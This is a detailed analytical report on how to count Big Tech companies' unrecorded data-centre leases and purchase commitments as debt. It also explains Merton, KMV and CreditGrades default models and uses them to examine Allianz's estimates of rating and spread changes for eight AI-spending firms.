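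S&P also has a rough test for leases that look too short. It expects the recorded liability to be at least three times the next year's rent, and may raise a smaller one to that level. Hyperion would pass at first, because three years' rent is about $9 billion and the liability would be $11 billion. A year later the liability would have fallen to about $8 billion, and S&P might add $1 billion. That would be a small adjustment for a building Meta may use for 20 years. S&P's analysts can go above three times if they decide Hyperion warrants it.

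The agencies have disagreed about Hyperion's guarantee. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraiser had valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. Yet according to The Information, the guarantee was one of the reasons S&P rated the project's bonds A+. Both decisions make sense if a payout is unlikely but would protect bondholders when they needed it. The appraisal is the weak point, because it probably assumes healthy demand for AI data centres, and Meta is most likely to leave if that demand has collapsed. S&P was also working for the venture that sold the bonds. It said it could change its treatment of the guarantee later.

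S&P looked beyond Oracle's balance sheet when it cut the company's rating in July. According to PPC Land, it included $260 billion of leases due to start between fiscal 2027 and 2029, plus $13 billion of purchase obligations, mainly for data-centre power. S&P probably considered leases that hadn't begun because ratings depend partly on forecasts. Lebowitz therefore went too far in writing that the agencies still rated these companies on their reported balance sheets. *Ratings & Analysis*, from the bond-market trade publication The DESK, also quotes S&P as saying it adjusts hyperscalers' debt for obligations that "behave like debt".

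Most commitments nevertheless remain outside the agencies' debt figures. Moody's put the adjusted debt of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at about $770 billion in mid-2026, according to 金融界, and left out most of their $2.8 trillion of further commitments. Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, said in October that "there is more (debt) out there that we are not seeing" but gave no estimate, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

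### The argument over counting everything

Adding the full $2.8 trillion to debt would treat future spending as if the companies had already borrowed the money. Purchase commitments are future operating costs or capital expenditure, like an airline's fuel bill for the next ten years. No lender adds that bill to the airline's debt, even if the airline has signed contracts for some of the fuel. Counting only the payments also leaves out what the companies get for them, such as servers that can earn revenue.

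David Gonzales, who co-wrote the Moody's report, has defended the companies on leases, telling Lichtenberg that they had not avoided a liability "through structuring". Days later, he told IFR that the accounting for Hyperion was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

An ordinary 15-year lease goes onto the balance sheet when it starts, so it is missing today only because it hasn't started. But at Hyperion, most of the possible cost could still be missing from the balance sheet after the opening. Meta's auditor, EY, approved Meta's accounting but found it "especially challenging" to judge whether Meta should consolidate the Hyperion venture.

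But the companies must make the payments even if the AI revenue never arrives. OpenAI accounts for roughly half of the $638 billion of future revenue that Oracle has under contract. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on its data centres. S&P warned that Oracle might then be unable to leave the leases, or might have to find new tenants on worse terms.

The assets wouldn't be much help in that situation either. Moody's notes that a company can't sell a data centre it leases or use it as security for a loan. It can sell chips it owns, but they soon go out of date, and buyers would be scarce if AI demand had collapsed. Renegotiating could also be difficult. Morgan Stanley's analysts told Axios that developers and suppliers can borrow against these contracts. A developer with its own loans to repay can't easily waive a tenant's rent.

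How much of a commitment to count as debt depends on the purpose. To compare companies' debts today, an analyst should include leases at present value and guarantees at their likely cost, and leave out ordinary chip orders. To test whether a company could survive a collapse in AI demand, the analyst should include every payment the company can't cancel, then ask whether the rest of the business could cover them.

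The choice can reverse the order of the companies. The table uses Lebowitz's figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, Meta's note for March and S&P's figures for Oracle. The figures add up to $1.65 trillion, the same as Nikkei's July total.

| Company | Leases not yet commenced, $ billion | Purchase and other contracts, $ billion | Leases as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 76 | 332 | 19 percent |
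| Amazon | 106 | 104 | 50 percent |
| Meta | 183 | 238 | 43 percent |
| Microsoft | 197 | 142 | 58 percent |
| Oracle | 260 | 13 | 95 percent |

Alphabet's total commitments are about 50 percent larger than Oracle's, but Oracle has more than three times as much in leases. Oracle is also a much weaker borrower, so counting every commitment as debt would make Alphabet look worse than Oracle because of the items that matter least to a lender. The lease figures have since changed, with Microsoft's reaching $329.1 billion in its latest accounts, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to 9fin, a news service for debt investors.

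### What Allianz's "nearly 150 percent" could include

The average increase in debt that Allianz reports, nearly 150 percent, is about the same as its figure for leases alone. If both figures use the same measure of debt, leases account for the whole increase and purchase commitments are not included.

Morgan Stanley's count allows a rough check because it lists leases that have not yet started separately from purchase commitments. The lease figure covers five companies, while the figures for recorded debt and purchase commitments cover seven.

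| Added to $770 billion of recorded debt | Amount | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Leases at present value (15 years, 5 percent) | $0.76 trillion | 99 percent |
| Leases at face value | $1.1 trillion | 143 percent |
| Purchase commitments | $1.7 trillion | 221 percent |
| Leases at face value and purchase commitments | $2.8 trillion | 364 percent |

Counting leases at face value fits Allianz's figure best. 9fin's figures also suggest that Allianz left out some commitments. For a similar group of companies, 9fin puts off-balance-sheet commitments at 77 percent of total obligations, so adding them to on-balance-sheet obligations would increase the total by about 335 percent.

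The results for individual companies are harder to explain. Allianz says that the debt burdens of Microsoft and Meta roughly quadruple. Microsoft's $329 billion of leases would quadruple its debt if its recorded debt were $110 billion. Lebowitz puts Meta's recorded debt at about $140 billion, so quadrupling it would take another $420 billion, which is almost exactly the sum of Meta's leases and purchase contracts in March.

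Adding Meta's $183 billion of leases would quadruple its debt only if Allianz started from about $61 billion. Allianz may have reached that figure by counting bonds and leaving out leases already running, since the study's headline measure is long-term debt. Otherwise, it probably counted some of Meta's purchase contracts as well. If the study's average increase for the eight companies is a simple average, Microsoft and Meta account for about half of it, and the increase at the other six averages only about 100 percent.

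The debt Allianz added probably consists mostly of leases counted at face value. Discounting them as in the 15-year example would reduce the increase from 150 percent to about 104 percent, so a company with $100 of reported debt would have about $204 rather than $250. But counting only signed rent leaves out renewals and guarantees, which at Hyperion could add more to Meta's exposure than discounting would subtract.

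## Estimating default risk from debt and share prices

Once a lender has estimated a company's debt, it still has to estimate how likely the company is to default. That depends on how far the value of the business exceeds the debt. The business as a whole has no market price, but its shares do, and their price reflects what investors think will be left for them after the lenders are repaid.

Allianz used three models that combine share prices with debt: the economist Robert Merton's original model, a version inspired by the credit-analysis firm KMV, and CreditGrades, which four financial firms published in 2002. All three assume that a company defaults when its assets are no longer worth enough to cover its debts.

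### Shares as an option

The idea comes from Merton's *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 1974. Suppose a company has a single $50 billion debt due in five years. If its assets are worth $80 billion on that day, the shareholders pay the debt and keep $30 billion. If the assets are worth $40 billion, the shareholders hand the company to the lenders and owe nothing more. The shareholders in effect hold a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy the assets for $50 billion.

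*Portfolio Management of Default Risk*, a 1993 KMV paper by Kealhofer and Bohn, treats a loan as two transactions. The lender buys a debt with no risk of default and sells the borrower a put option, which is the right to hand over the company's assets instead of repaying the loan. The borrower pays for the put through the credit spread.

Traders already had a formula for pricing options, so Merton could apply it to companies. It uses these quantities:

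- *V* is the market value of the company's assets, and *σ* is their volatility, the standard deviation of their yearly returns.
- *E* is the market value of the shares, and *σE* is the volatility of the shares.
- *F* is the debt, due in *T* years.
- *r* is the interest rate on safe bonds.
- N(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable (one that follows the standard bell curve) falls below *x*.

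Two equations link the shares to the assets:

*E* = *V* × N(*d1*) − *F* × e^(−*rT*) × N(*d2*)

*σE* = (*V* ÷ *E*) × N(*d1*) × *σ*

where

*d1* = [ln(*V* ÷ *F*) + (*r* + *σ*² ÷ 2) × *T*] ÷ (*σ* × √*T*)

*d2* = *d1* − *σ* × √*T*

An analyst can look up the share value and the debt, and can estimate share volatility from past prices. That leaves two equations with two unknowns, *V* and *σ*. KMV preferred to guess *σ*, calculate *V* for each day of the past year, use the changes in *V* to calculate a new *σ*, and repeat until *σ* settled. KMV maintained that solving the two equations directly gave bad results, but Bharath and Shumway (2006), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model*, found that the direct method predicted defaults about as well.

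The distance to default is then *d2*, the number of standard deviations between the expected value of the assets and the debt, on a logarithmic scale. The probability of default is N(−*d2*). This calculation assumes that assets grow at the safe interest rate, as is conventional for pricing bonds. Analysts who want to forecast actual defaults replace *r* with the growth they expect, which is higher for most companies and so gives a lower probability of default.

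The formula also gives the value of the debt, *D*, and from that the credit spread:

*D* = *V* × N(−*d1*) + *F* × e^(−*rT*) × N(*d2*)

spread = −ln(*D* ÷ *F*) ÷ *T* − *r*

### One company, before and after

Suppose a company has assets of $1,000 billion, debt of $50 billion due in five years, and asset volatility of 30 percent. The risk-free interest rate is 4 percent.

1. The logarithm of 1,000 ÷ 50 is 3.00.
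2. The growth term is (0.04 − 0.045) × 5, or −0.025, which brings the total to 2.97.
3. One standard deviation over five years is 0.30 × √5, or 0.67.
4. Dividing 2.97 by 0.67 gives a distance to default of 4.4.
5. N(−4.4) is about 0.0005 percent, or one chance in 210,000 of default.

An analyst would arrive at these assets from a share value of $959 billion and share volatility of 31 percent.

If the debt rises by 150 percent, to $125 billion, and the assets stay unchanged, the logarithm in the first step falls to 2.08 and the distance to default falls to 3.1. The probability of default rises to 0.11 percent, which is 230 times higher but still only one chance in 900.

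Lenders rarely lose everything in a default. If they lose 60 percent, the expected loss is 0.066 percent over five years, or 1.3 basis points a year. Merton's own spread formula gives about a third of a basis point, because lenders in his model lose less in a default than real lenders do. In the model, they take over assets that have usually fallen only a little below the debt, so in this example they lose about 16 percent on average.

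A rise in volatility can do as much damage as the extra debt:

| Debt, $ billion | Asset volatility | Distance to default | Five-year default probability | Expected loss, basis points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 percent | 4.4 | 0.0005 percent | Under 0.01 |
| 125 | 30 percent | 3.1 | 0.11 percent | 1.3 |
| 50 | 40 percent | 3.1 | 0.09 percent | 1.1 |
| 125 | 40 percent | 2.1 | 1.8 percent | 21 |

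Ten points of extra volatility have nearly the same effect as 150 percent more debt. The combined effect is much larger than the sum of the two, because the first change uses up the safety margin that would have absorbed the second. Allianz found that adding leases equal to 150 percent of debt raised its panel's model spreads by only about 10 basis points, with wide differences between companies. The table suggests that an average like this can mislead, because a weak, volatile company may account for most of the increase while a strong company's spread barely changes.

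The example leaves assets unchanged when debt rises, which is a harsh assumption for leases because a tenant gets the use of a building in return for its rent. If the analyst instead holds share value and share volatility constant and adds the present value of the new debt to assets, the default probability rises to 0.036 percent, a third of the figure with assets unchanged. This is reasonable if investors already knew about the leases when they set the share price and the buildings are worth what they cost. It is too generous if demand for AI computing falls short.

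### PIMCO's argument about AI spending

In May 2026, Karoui used his asset-substitution argument to explain why stock-market investors had become more positive about technology while the hyperscalers' bonds had lagged other investment-grade bonds. In option terms, the uncertainty of AI spending makes the shareholders' call more valuable and increases the risk to lenders, who have in effect sold a put, even if the spending raises the value of the assets. The extra debt also raises the put's strike price, which is the amount the assets must be worth for the lenders to be repaid in full.

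Suppose AI spending raises the example company's assets from $1,000 billion to $1,200 billion, its debt from $50 billion to $125 billion, and the volatility of its assets from 30 to 40 percent. The total value of its shares rises about 14 percent, from $959 billion to roughly $1,098 billion, but its five-year default probability also rises, from 0.0005 percent to 1.1 percent. Share and bond prices can therefore move in opposite directions even when both are accurate.

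But AI spending doesn't by itself imply a higher default risk. If the assets rose to $1,200 billion with no change in debt or volatility, the lenders would be slightly safer. Karoui's argument depends on debt and uncertainty growing faster than assets.

### KMV and the record of real defaults

KMV, founded in San Francisco in 1989, turned Merton's theory into a product that banks could use. Under Merton's theory, a company could default only on the date its debt fell due. KMV instead assumed that a company defaults as soon as its assets fall below a threshold, according to Carr (2006), in *Harvard's Financial Scientist*.

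KMV called this threshold the default point. Vasicek, one of KMV's founders, defines it in *Structural Models in Credit Valuation* (2012) as the total the company must pay within the period being studied. Bharath and Shumway, like many academics, used a rule of thumb that sets it at all short-term debt plus half of long-term debt. Under this rule, a company with $20 billion due within a year and $80 billion due later would have a default point of $60 billion.

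KMV also stopped relying on the normal curve, because asset values fall sharply more often than the curve predicts and companies sometimes borrow more as they get into trouble. Instead, it collected past defaults, grouped companies by their distance to default, and counted how many in each group had defaulted. The observed rates in the table below come from Vasicek. His normal-curve column counts large rises in asset value as well as large falls, so the table uses normal-curve figures for falls alone.

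| Distance to default | Default probability on the normal curve | Default rate KMV observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 4 | 0.003 percent | 0.97 percent |
| 6 | Practically zero | 0.25 percent |
| 8 | Practically zero | 0.08 percent |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.03 percent |

At a distance to default of 4, companies defaulted about 300 times as often as the normal curve predicts. Moody's bought KMV in 2002 and still sells a version of the model. By 2019 its database held records of more than 11,700 defaults since 1973, according to Moody's Analytics' *CreditEdge Training* (2019). For non-financial companies, the model never reports a yearly default probability below 0.01 percent.

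Distances to default from different sources are not always comparable. Kealhofer and Bohn describe a company with assets of $150 million, debt of $75 million and volatility of 17 percent. They divide the $75 million gap between assets and debt by a standard deviation of about $25 million and get a distance of 3. On Merton's logarithmic scale, the same company has a distance of about 4.

### Why a rating can fall before the spread moves

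Grades at the safe end of the rating scale differ very little in default risk. Vasicek's slides match bank ratings to default probabilities of 0.02 percent for AAA, 0.05 percent for AA, 0.10 percent for A and 0.20 percent for BBB. If these are yearly rates, a company that drops from AAA to A becomes five times as likely to default, but the extra risk is only 0.08 percentage points a year. If lenders lose 60 percent on default, that extra risk is worth about 5 basis points of spread.

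The example company shows how much the rating depends on the choice of model. On the normal curve, its default probability after the increase in debt is 0.11 percent over five years, or about 0.02 percent a year. That still matches AAA on Vasicek's scale, even though the probability has risen 230-fold.

The result is very different with KMV's observed default rates. Over one year, the company's distance to default falls from about 10 to 6.9. If we interpolate between the table's rows and again treat the rates as yearly, its default probability rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.15 percent. The rating falls from between AAA and AA to between A and BBB, but the expected loss grows by only about 7 basis points a year. Allianz reports a similar pattern and gives the same explanation, that distance to default is still too large for spreads to react.

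This calculation counts all of the company's debt in the default point. If the debt were all long-term and only half of it counted, the distance to default would still be about 9 after the increase, and the rating would be near AA. An analyst's choice of default point can therefore matter as much as the added debt. It matters especially for leases that start in 2029, because none of their rent is due in the next year.

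### CreditGrades and the uncertain barrier

Merton's model tends to understate the risk of default on short-term debt. It assumes that the value of a company's assets moves in small steps, so if the assets start well above the debt, the modeled chance of default within a few months is almost zero. Lenders still charge for that risk, partly because companies sometimes fail suddenly after hidden problems emerge.

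CreditGrades, whose creators came from RiskMetrics, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank, deals with this by treating the default barrier as unknown. In *CreditGrades Technical Document*, Finger, Finkelstein and colleagues (2002) argue that outsiders learn a company's exact leverage only when it defaults. A company that looks well above the barrier may already be close to it.

The model sets the barrier at *L* × *D*, where *D* is debt per share and *L* is the share of the debt that lenders recover in a default. *L* averages 0.5, with a standard deviation (*λ*) of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. Both numbers come from a study of about 300 non-financial US companies that defaulted between 1987 and 1997. With *S* as the share price, *σE* as share volatility and *L* at its average, the formulas are:

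asset value per share = *S* + *L* × *D*

asset volatility *σ* = *σE* × *S* ÷ (*S* + *L* × *D*)

The probability of surviving for *t* years is:

N(−*A* ÷ 2 + ln(*d*) ÷ *A*) − *d* × N(−*A* ÷ 2 − ln(*d*) ÷ *A*)

where *d* = (*S* + *L* × *D*) ÷ (*L* × *D*) × e^(*λ*²) and *A*² = *σ*² × *t* + *λ*².

The uncertainty *λ* enters *A* in full on the first day, while the part that comes from volatility builds up over time, so *λ* matters most in the short run. For a company with assets worth twice the average barrier and asset volatility of 25 percent, the chance of default within six months would be about 0.01 percent if the barrier were known exactly. With *λ* at 0.3, it is 3.6 percent. Some of that increase is an artifact of the formula, which gives this company a 1.3 percent chance of having defaulted at time zero. Finger and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it because it keeps the formula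 simple and makes short-term spreads more realistic.

The uncertain barrier has little effect on the estimated default risk of a very safe company. Under CreditGrades, the example company with $125 billion of debt has practically no chance of defaulting within a year and about a 0.08 percent chance within five years, close to the 0.11 percent from Merton's model. A standard deviation of 0.3 is too small to matter when assets are about 15 times the average barrier.

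The hyperscalers' leverage is uncertain, though. Nobody knows how much Meta will pay on its Hyperion guarantee, and a lender could represent that by raising *λ* instead of adding a fixed sum to the debt. Allianz's decision to add leases also has some support in CreditGrades, which counts capital leases (leases that accounting rules of the time treated as borrowing) as debt but excludes bills owed to suppliers.

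### What the models leave out

All three models rely on share prices, so a fall in the stock market makes a company look less creditworthy even if its debts and earnings haven't changed. Suppose the shares of the example company, now with $125 billion of debt, lose half their value. With asset volatility still at 30 percent, the five-year default probability rises from 0.11 percent to 1.5 percent. If volatility also rises to 40 percent, as it might in a crash, the probability is nearly 8 percent. During a boom, high share prices and low volatility can keep the estimated probability low despite a large increase in debt.

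Volatility matters so much that some researchers use little else. *Chronicle of a death foretold*, a Bank of England paper, tests a simplified measure of financial soundness that amounts to 1 divided by share volatility. The period used to measure volatility therefore affects the result. Finger and colleagues tried several periods and found that estimates based on about 750 to 1,000 trading days, or three to four years, best matched the market price of default insurance. Estimates based on such a long period react slowly when a company changes its business, such as when a software company starts building data centres on a huge scale.

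Ratings based on market prices also change often. Wang, Moore and Dwyer report in *Moody's Market Implied Ratings* that 66 percent of ratings implied by bond prices changed over a year, compared with 32 percent of Moody's own ratings. Changes of three notches or more affected 8.2 percent of the implied ratings and 1.3 percent of Moody's. These figures are only for ratings implied by bond prices, but the paper describes market-implied ratings in general as much more volatile than Moody's own and says they sometimes overreact.

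The models also take little account of when payments fall due. Merton assumed a single debt with no interest payments before the final date. Under that assumption, a company that must repay $125 billion next April can appear as risky as one that will pay it in rent over 15 years, if the analyst uses the same *T* for both. KMV's default point helps by giving more weight to short-term debt. But none of the models measures whether a company has enough cash to pay next month's bills. They assume that a company with valuable assets can always sell some, issue shares or borrow more, which may not be true during a panic.

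### How well the models predict defaults

Bharath and Shumway tested a version of the KMV model on US companies from 1980 to 2003, a period with 1,449 defaults. Each quarter they ranked the companies by estimated default risk and divided them into ten equal groups. The riskiest group contained 64.9 percent of the companies that went on to default. A random ranking would have put 10 percent there, and a ranking by the market value of their shares put 35.7 percent there.

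The model's equations may contribute little to its accuracy. Bharath and Shumway also built a crude version that added debt to share value and estimated asset volatility with a rule of thumb. Its riskiest group contained 65.8 percent of defaults. The accuracy seems to come from comparing debt with market value and adjusting for volatility, which all three of Allianz's models do. An error in the debt figure or the share price would affect all three, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result is right.

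There is also much less evidence for very safe companies. The safer half of the companies in the study accounted for only 6.5 percent of the defaults, or about 94. That supports the ranking, but it leaves few cases for checking whether a company's true default risk is 0.03 percent or 0.15 percent, and Allianz's results depend on such distinctions.

The models can give useful early warnings. Carr recounts Merton's example of Xerox, whose shares fell from $29.75 in March 2000 to $4.63 at the end of the year. Merton's model signalled trouble before Moody's cut the company to junk on 1 December, because the share price had already dropped. One success doesn't show how often the model gives false alarms. Wang and colleagues report that market-implied ratings usually change before Moody's ratings do. They also note that market measures identify near-term default risk better, while Moody's ratings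 are at least as good over longer periods. That is a reason for someone buying a ten-year bond not to automatically prefer the model to the agency.

### How well they predict spreads

The models do worse at explaining what lenders charge. In 3,833 observations of default-swap prices, Bharath and Shumway found that the Merton probability on its own explained 10 percent of the variation in the default risk those prices implied, while the crude version explained 26 percent. Finger and colleagues had more success with CreditGrades, which they designed to match swap prices. In 6,194 quotes on 122 US companies, 88 percent of their volatility estimates were within 10 percent of the level needed to reproduce the market price. But they had chosen the estimation method to fit that market. It also tended to set volatility too low for the strongest companies, and only ten of the 122 were rated AA or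 AAA.

Merton's model usually puts spreads too low, above all for safe companies and short periods. Culp, Nozawa and Veronesi (2014), in *Option-Based Credit Spreads*, compared its results with actual bonds:

| Type of bond | Actual spread | Merton model |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade, about three months | 0.60 percent | Zero |
| Ba, two years | 3.74 percent | 0.30 percent |

More elaborate models only partly close the gap. *Explaining the Level of Credit Spreads* cites a 2003 study by Huang and Huang in which a wide range of structural models typically explained only 20 to 30 percent of the spread on investment-grade bonds.

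Culp and colleagues also found evidence that Merton's basic idea is sound. They imagined a company that owned only shares in the S&P 500 index and had issued bonds to buy them. Such a bond is worth a Treasury bond minus a put option on the index, and both have market prices. For bonds as safe as those rated Aaa or Aa, the resulting two-year spread was 0.54 percent, compared with 0.53 percent on real ones. So treating a risky bond as a safe bond minus a put works well when the put has its market price. The model's error comes from calculating the put's price with a bell curve, which makes crashes too rare. Investors also seem to demand a higher return for bearing losses that arrive in a crash, when they can least afford them.

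Researchers still disagree about how large the error is for safe companies. In *The Myth of the Credit Spread Puzzle*, Feldhütter and Schaefer (2018) used a new method of estimating default rates and found that a standard structural model matched investment-grade spreads well but produced spreads that were too low for junk bonds. In *Is the credit spread puzzle a myth?*, Bai, Goldstein and Yang (2020) reported that this result reversed when they used the market value of debt, as the theory requires, instead of its book value. They concluded that the model needs to include sudden jumps in asset values, and that investors demand a large premium for bearing the risk of these jumps.

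If Bai and colleagues are right, a low model spread is poor evidence that a technology company's bonds pay enough. In the worked example, the extra debt justifies about 1 basis point of spread using the normal curve and about 7 using KMV's observed default rates. Neither figure includes compensation for the risk that the company gets into trouble when the rest of the market does.

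## What the models say about the eight companies

Allianz ran its models on the eight companies with the debt already on their balance sheets, then again with off-balance-sheet commitments added.

### Recognised debt alone

The companies' leverage at mid-2026, based on recognised debt, ranged from 0.2 to 6.8 percent. The models rated most of them between Aaa and A, in line with their agency ratings and market prices, but rated Meta, Oracle and SpaceX below their formal ratings. Allianz attributes the lower ratings to high leverage at Meta and volatile share prices at Oracle and SpaceX.

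Meta's leverage is high only compared with the rest of this group. GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers* put its debt at $83.7 billion in July and its shares at $1.64 trillion, so debt was about 5 percent of the two combined. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for both Alphabet and Amazon. Meta also held $106.2 billion of cash, more than it owed. The models include that cash through the value of the shares, but assume it is no safer than the rest of the business. A lender would usually give the cash more weight, at least until Meta spends it on data centres.

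Oracle doesn't fit the reported range. With $129.5 billion of debt and shares worth $361 billion, its leverage was about 26 percent. Leverage of 6.8 percent with that much debt would require shares worth almost $1.8 trillion. Counting only half the debt, as KMV's rule of thumb does for long-term borrowing, still gives 13 percent. Allianz must therefore measure leverage in some other way or leave Oracle out of the range.

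Debt is also part of the reason Oracle's shares are volatile. If the whole business lost 10 percent of its value, or about $49 billion, shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss, and their shares would fall by almost 14 percent.

The SpaceX result rests on very little data. Its shares began trading on 12 June and rose 19 percent that day (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO*, 2026). Less than a week later they fell 8.3 percent in two days (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price*, 2026). By the end of June there were only 12 days of closing prices, whereas CreditGrades performed best in testing with three to four years of prices. If those 12 days gave a volatility estimate of 60 percent, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 42 to 105 percent. The shares did stay volatile, and by late July they were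 39 percent below their peak. SpaceX was probably risky, as the models indicated, but 12 days of prices were too few to measure that risk precisely.

Moody's rated Oracle Baa2 and SpaceX Baa1 in July. If Allianz uses whole letter grades, "weaker than their formal rating" means Ba or below, so both companies would be junk in the models before any commitments were added.

### After adding the commitments

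With commitments included, the effective debt burdens of Microsoft and Meta roughly quadruple. Microsoft's model-implied rating falls from Aaa to A, and Meta's from Baa to Ba.

Meta's fall matters more, although it is smaller, because it would take Meta to Ba, which is junk, while Microsoft would still be four notches above junk even at A3, the lowest A grade. But funds that avoid junk go by the agencies' ratings, so a Ba from a model doesn't force anyone to sell, and Meta's actual ratings in July were Aa3 and AA-. S&P did change its outlook on Meta from stable to negative on 30 October, according to the Chinese technology publication 字母榜's *在座各位AI，都是“垃圾”* (2026).

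A rough calculation shows how much Meta's result depends on the assumptions. It uses the July figures, a 4 percent interest rate and KMV's observed default rates, which are matched to the grades in Vasicek's slides. The asset volatilities are guesses.

| Assumptions | Yearly default rate, recognised debt | Yearly default rate, debt quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| Asset volatility 35 percent, all debt counted | 0.06 percent (AA to A) | 0.6 percent (below BBB) |
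| Asset volatility 45 percent, all debt counted | 0.18 percent (about BBB) | 1.5 percent (well below BBB) |
| Asset volatility 35 percent, half the added debt and half the original counted | 0.03 percent (AAA to AA) | 0.18 percent (about BBB) |

The second row comes closest to Allianz's starting grade of Baa, but only with a high volatility for a company whose problem is supposed to be leverage. Meta stays just inside investment grade in the third row. Quadrupling the debt clearly weakens Meta in all three cases, but whether it ends up as junk depends on how the analyst treats debt that isn't due for years.

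Allianz also found that including the commitments raised the average model-implied spread about sixfold, while the market price of default insurance on the panel roughly doubled over the past year. In a separate test, adding the leases raised the average spread by only about 10 basis points. If both results describe the same change, the spread rose from a low base of about 2 basis points to about 12.

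A starting point that low would also help explain why Allianz found that AI profits, even if they arrive, would do little to narrow spreads, since a spread of 2 basis points can fall by at most 2.

### How far is "one to two notches"?

Allianz's two examples fit its "1-2 notches" only if it is counting whole letter grades:

| Model-implied change | Letter grades | Notches on Moody's full scale |
|---|---|---|
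| Microsoft, Aaa to A | 2 | 4 to 6 |
| Meta, Baa to Ba | 1 | 1 to 5 |

The difference can reverse conclusions about whether the market has reacted enough. The Swiss asset manager Vontobel wrote in *Credit at a crossroads* (2026) that hyperscaler bonds already traded like those of companies rated two to three notches lower. For Microsoft, Allianz's models imply a larger fall, of at least four notches. Taken literally, though, Allianz's statement would suggest that bond prices already reflected a larger fall than its models implied.

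The German press releases and the Dutch article don't show which scale is meant, because their terms, *Ratingstufen* and *ratingstappen*, both mean "rating steps."

The publications also differ on how many companies the result applies to. Allianz describes an average fall of one to two notches, and Allianz Trade's Hamburg release a fall of up to two. Johan Geeroms, director of risk underwriting for Allianz Trade in the Benelux countries, told Analist.nl that credit quality fell by one to two steps at "several" companies. If no company falls more than two letter grades and the average fall is at least one, at least half of the eight companies must get worse. Geeroms's description allows for some companies' ratings not to change.

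### The ranking against other US companies

Because model spreads barely move for safe companies, Allianz also ranked the eight against US corporate borrowers. The strongest was at the 97th percentile, meaning its model-implied credit quality was better than that of about 97 percent of those borrowers. The weakest was at the 2nd percentile, and the average was near the 62nd, which Allianz calls "barely better than a median credit".

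That average probably doesn't describe any of the eight. If Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had an average rank of 15, the other five would need to average about 90 to bring the panel to 62, and there might be no company near the middle. Removing the weakest company alone would raise the average to about 71.

A simple average also gives every company the same weight, but most bond investors don't hold them in equal amounts. GlobalCapital lists the debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Oracle accounts for 4 percent of the four companies' total share value but 26 percent of their debt. An investor who bought their bonds in proportion to the amount outstanding would own a lot of Oracle bonds, so the portfolio's average rank could be well below the simple average for the companies.

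Whether the 2nd percentile is alarming depends on the comparison group. If the group includes only investment-grade companies, a borrower rated BBB- belongs near the bottom, and it would not be surprising to find Oracle there. Allianz refers to the "broad corporate credit universe", which suggests that junk-rated companies are included. In that case, the models rank one of the eight below almost every struggling company in the country, even though the agencies rate it investment grade. If that company is SpaceX, the low ranking could easily be due to its having only a few weeks of share prices.

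Allianz's account of what could change the ranking is better supported. High share prices and low volatility have kept the companies' ranks up, while new debt has lowered them. Share prices can reverse in a quarter, but the debt is contractual, and the leases will move onto the balance sheets on a fixed schedule through 2031 (some of Meta's start later). If share prices stay where they are, the results on recognised debt will gradually move towards the weaker results that already include the leases.

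### The stress tests

Allianz tested what it calls a severe market repricing, in which share prices fall 10 percent, volatility rises by 10 percentage points and debt grows by 50 percent. The panel's distance to default fell by two standard deviations, and the average model spread rose by about 20 basis points. Adding leases equal to 150 percent of debt raised the spread by about half as much.

To help separate these effects, the table applies Merton's model over five years to the example company used earlier, which has assets of $1,000 billion, debt of $50 billion and asset volatility of 30 percent. Where debt rises, the calculations hold the value of the shares constant unless the scenario changes that value.

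| Change | Distance to default | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | |
| Shares down 10 percent | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Debt up 50 percent | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Share volatility up 10 points | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| All three | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Debt up 150 percent, nothing else | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The combined fall of 1.7 is close to Allianz's result of two. Most of it comes from volatility, and the drop in share prices contributes almost nothing. A ten-point rise in volatility has a larger effect than debt growth of 150 percent, which fits Allianz's finding that spreads are less sensitive to debt than to a market repricing.

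The spread results are less similar. After all three changes, the expected loss on the example company is about 4 basis points a year, while Allianz's average spread increase is 20 basis points. Weaker companies such as Oracle and SpaceX probably account for much of that average, and Allianz reports wide differences between companies in the lease test.

Even 10 or 20 basis points would matter to bondholders who measure their returns against government bonds, because Subran and colleagues estimate that these investors have a cushion of only about 10. The lease result would use up that cushion, and the market scenario would use up twice that amount. Actual spreads can move much further, as SpaceX's did within weeks of its first bond sale.

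### Is a 10 percent fall severe?

It isn't severe for these shares. MSCI cites a report that Meta's stock dropped 10 percent on its results in July 2026, and at least six of the eight companies' shares fell much further over the course of 2022. According to Statista (2023), Apple lost 27 percent that year, Microsoft 29 percent and Alphabet 39 percent. Amazon lost about half its value and Meta almost two-thirds, while the S&P 500 index fell 19 percent. FA Magazine (2022) reported that Nvidia had lost at least a third by December.

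The debt part of the scenario is mild too. The panel's long-term debt grew by 86 percent in the year to mid-2026, so a "severe" increase of 50 percent would be a slowdown. The 10-point rise in volatility is the only demanding part of the scenario.

A larger fall in share prices alone would not change the result much. If the example company's shares fell 40 percent instead of 10, with the other two changes as before, its distance to default would be 2.4 instead of 2.7. But volatility usually rises when shares fall that far. If it rose by 20 points as well, the distance would fall to 1.7 and the five-year default probability would rise from 0.3 percent to about 4 percent. The expected loss would be roughly 49 basis points a year, 12 times the loss in the version based on Allianz's scenario.

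Allianz looks back at mid-2022, which it calls "the natural stress test". The companies had far less debt then, but they still appeared vulnerable in the models. Allianz concludes that volatility and the time horizon matter more than interest rates or the level of share prices.

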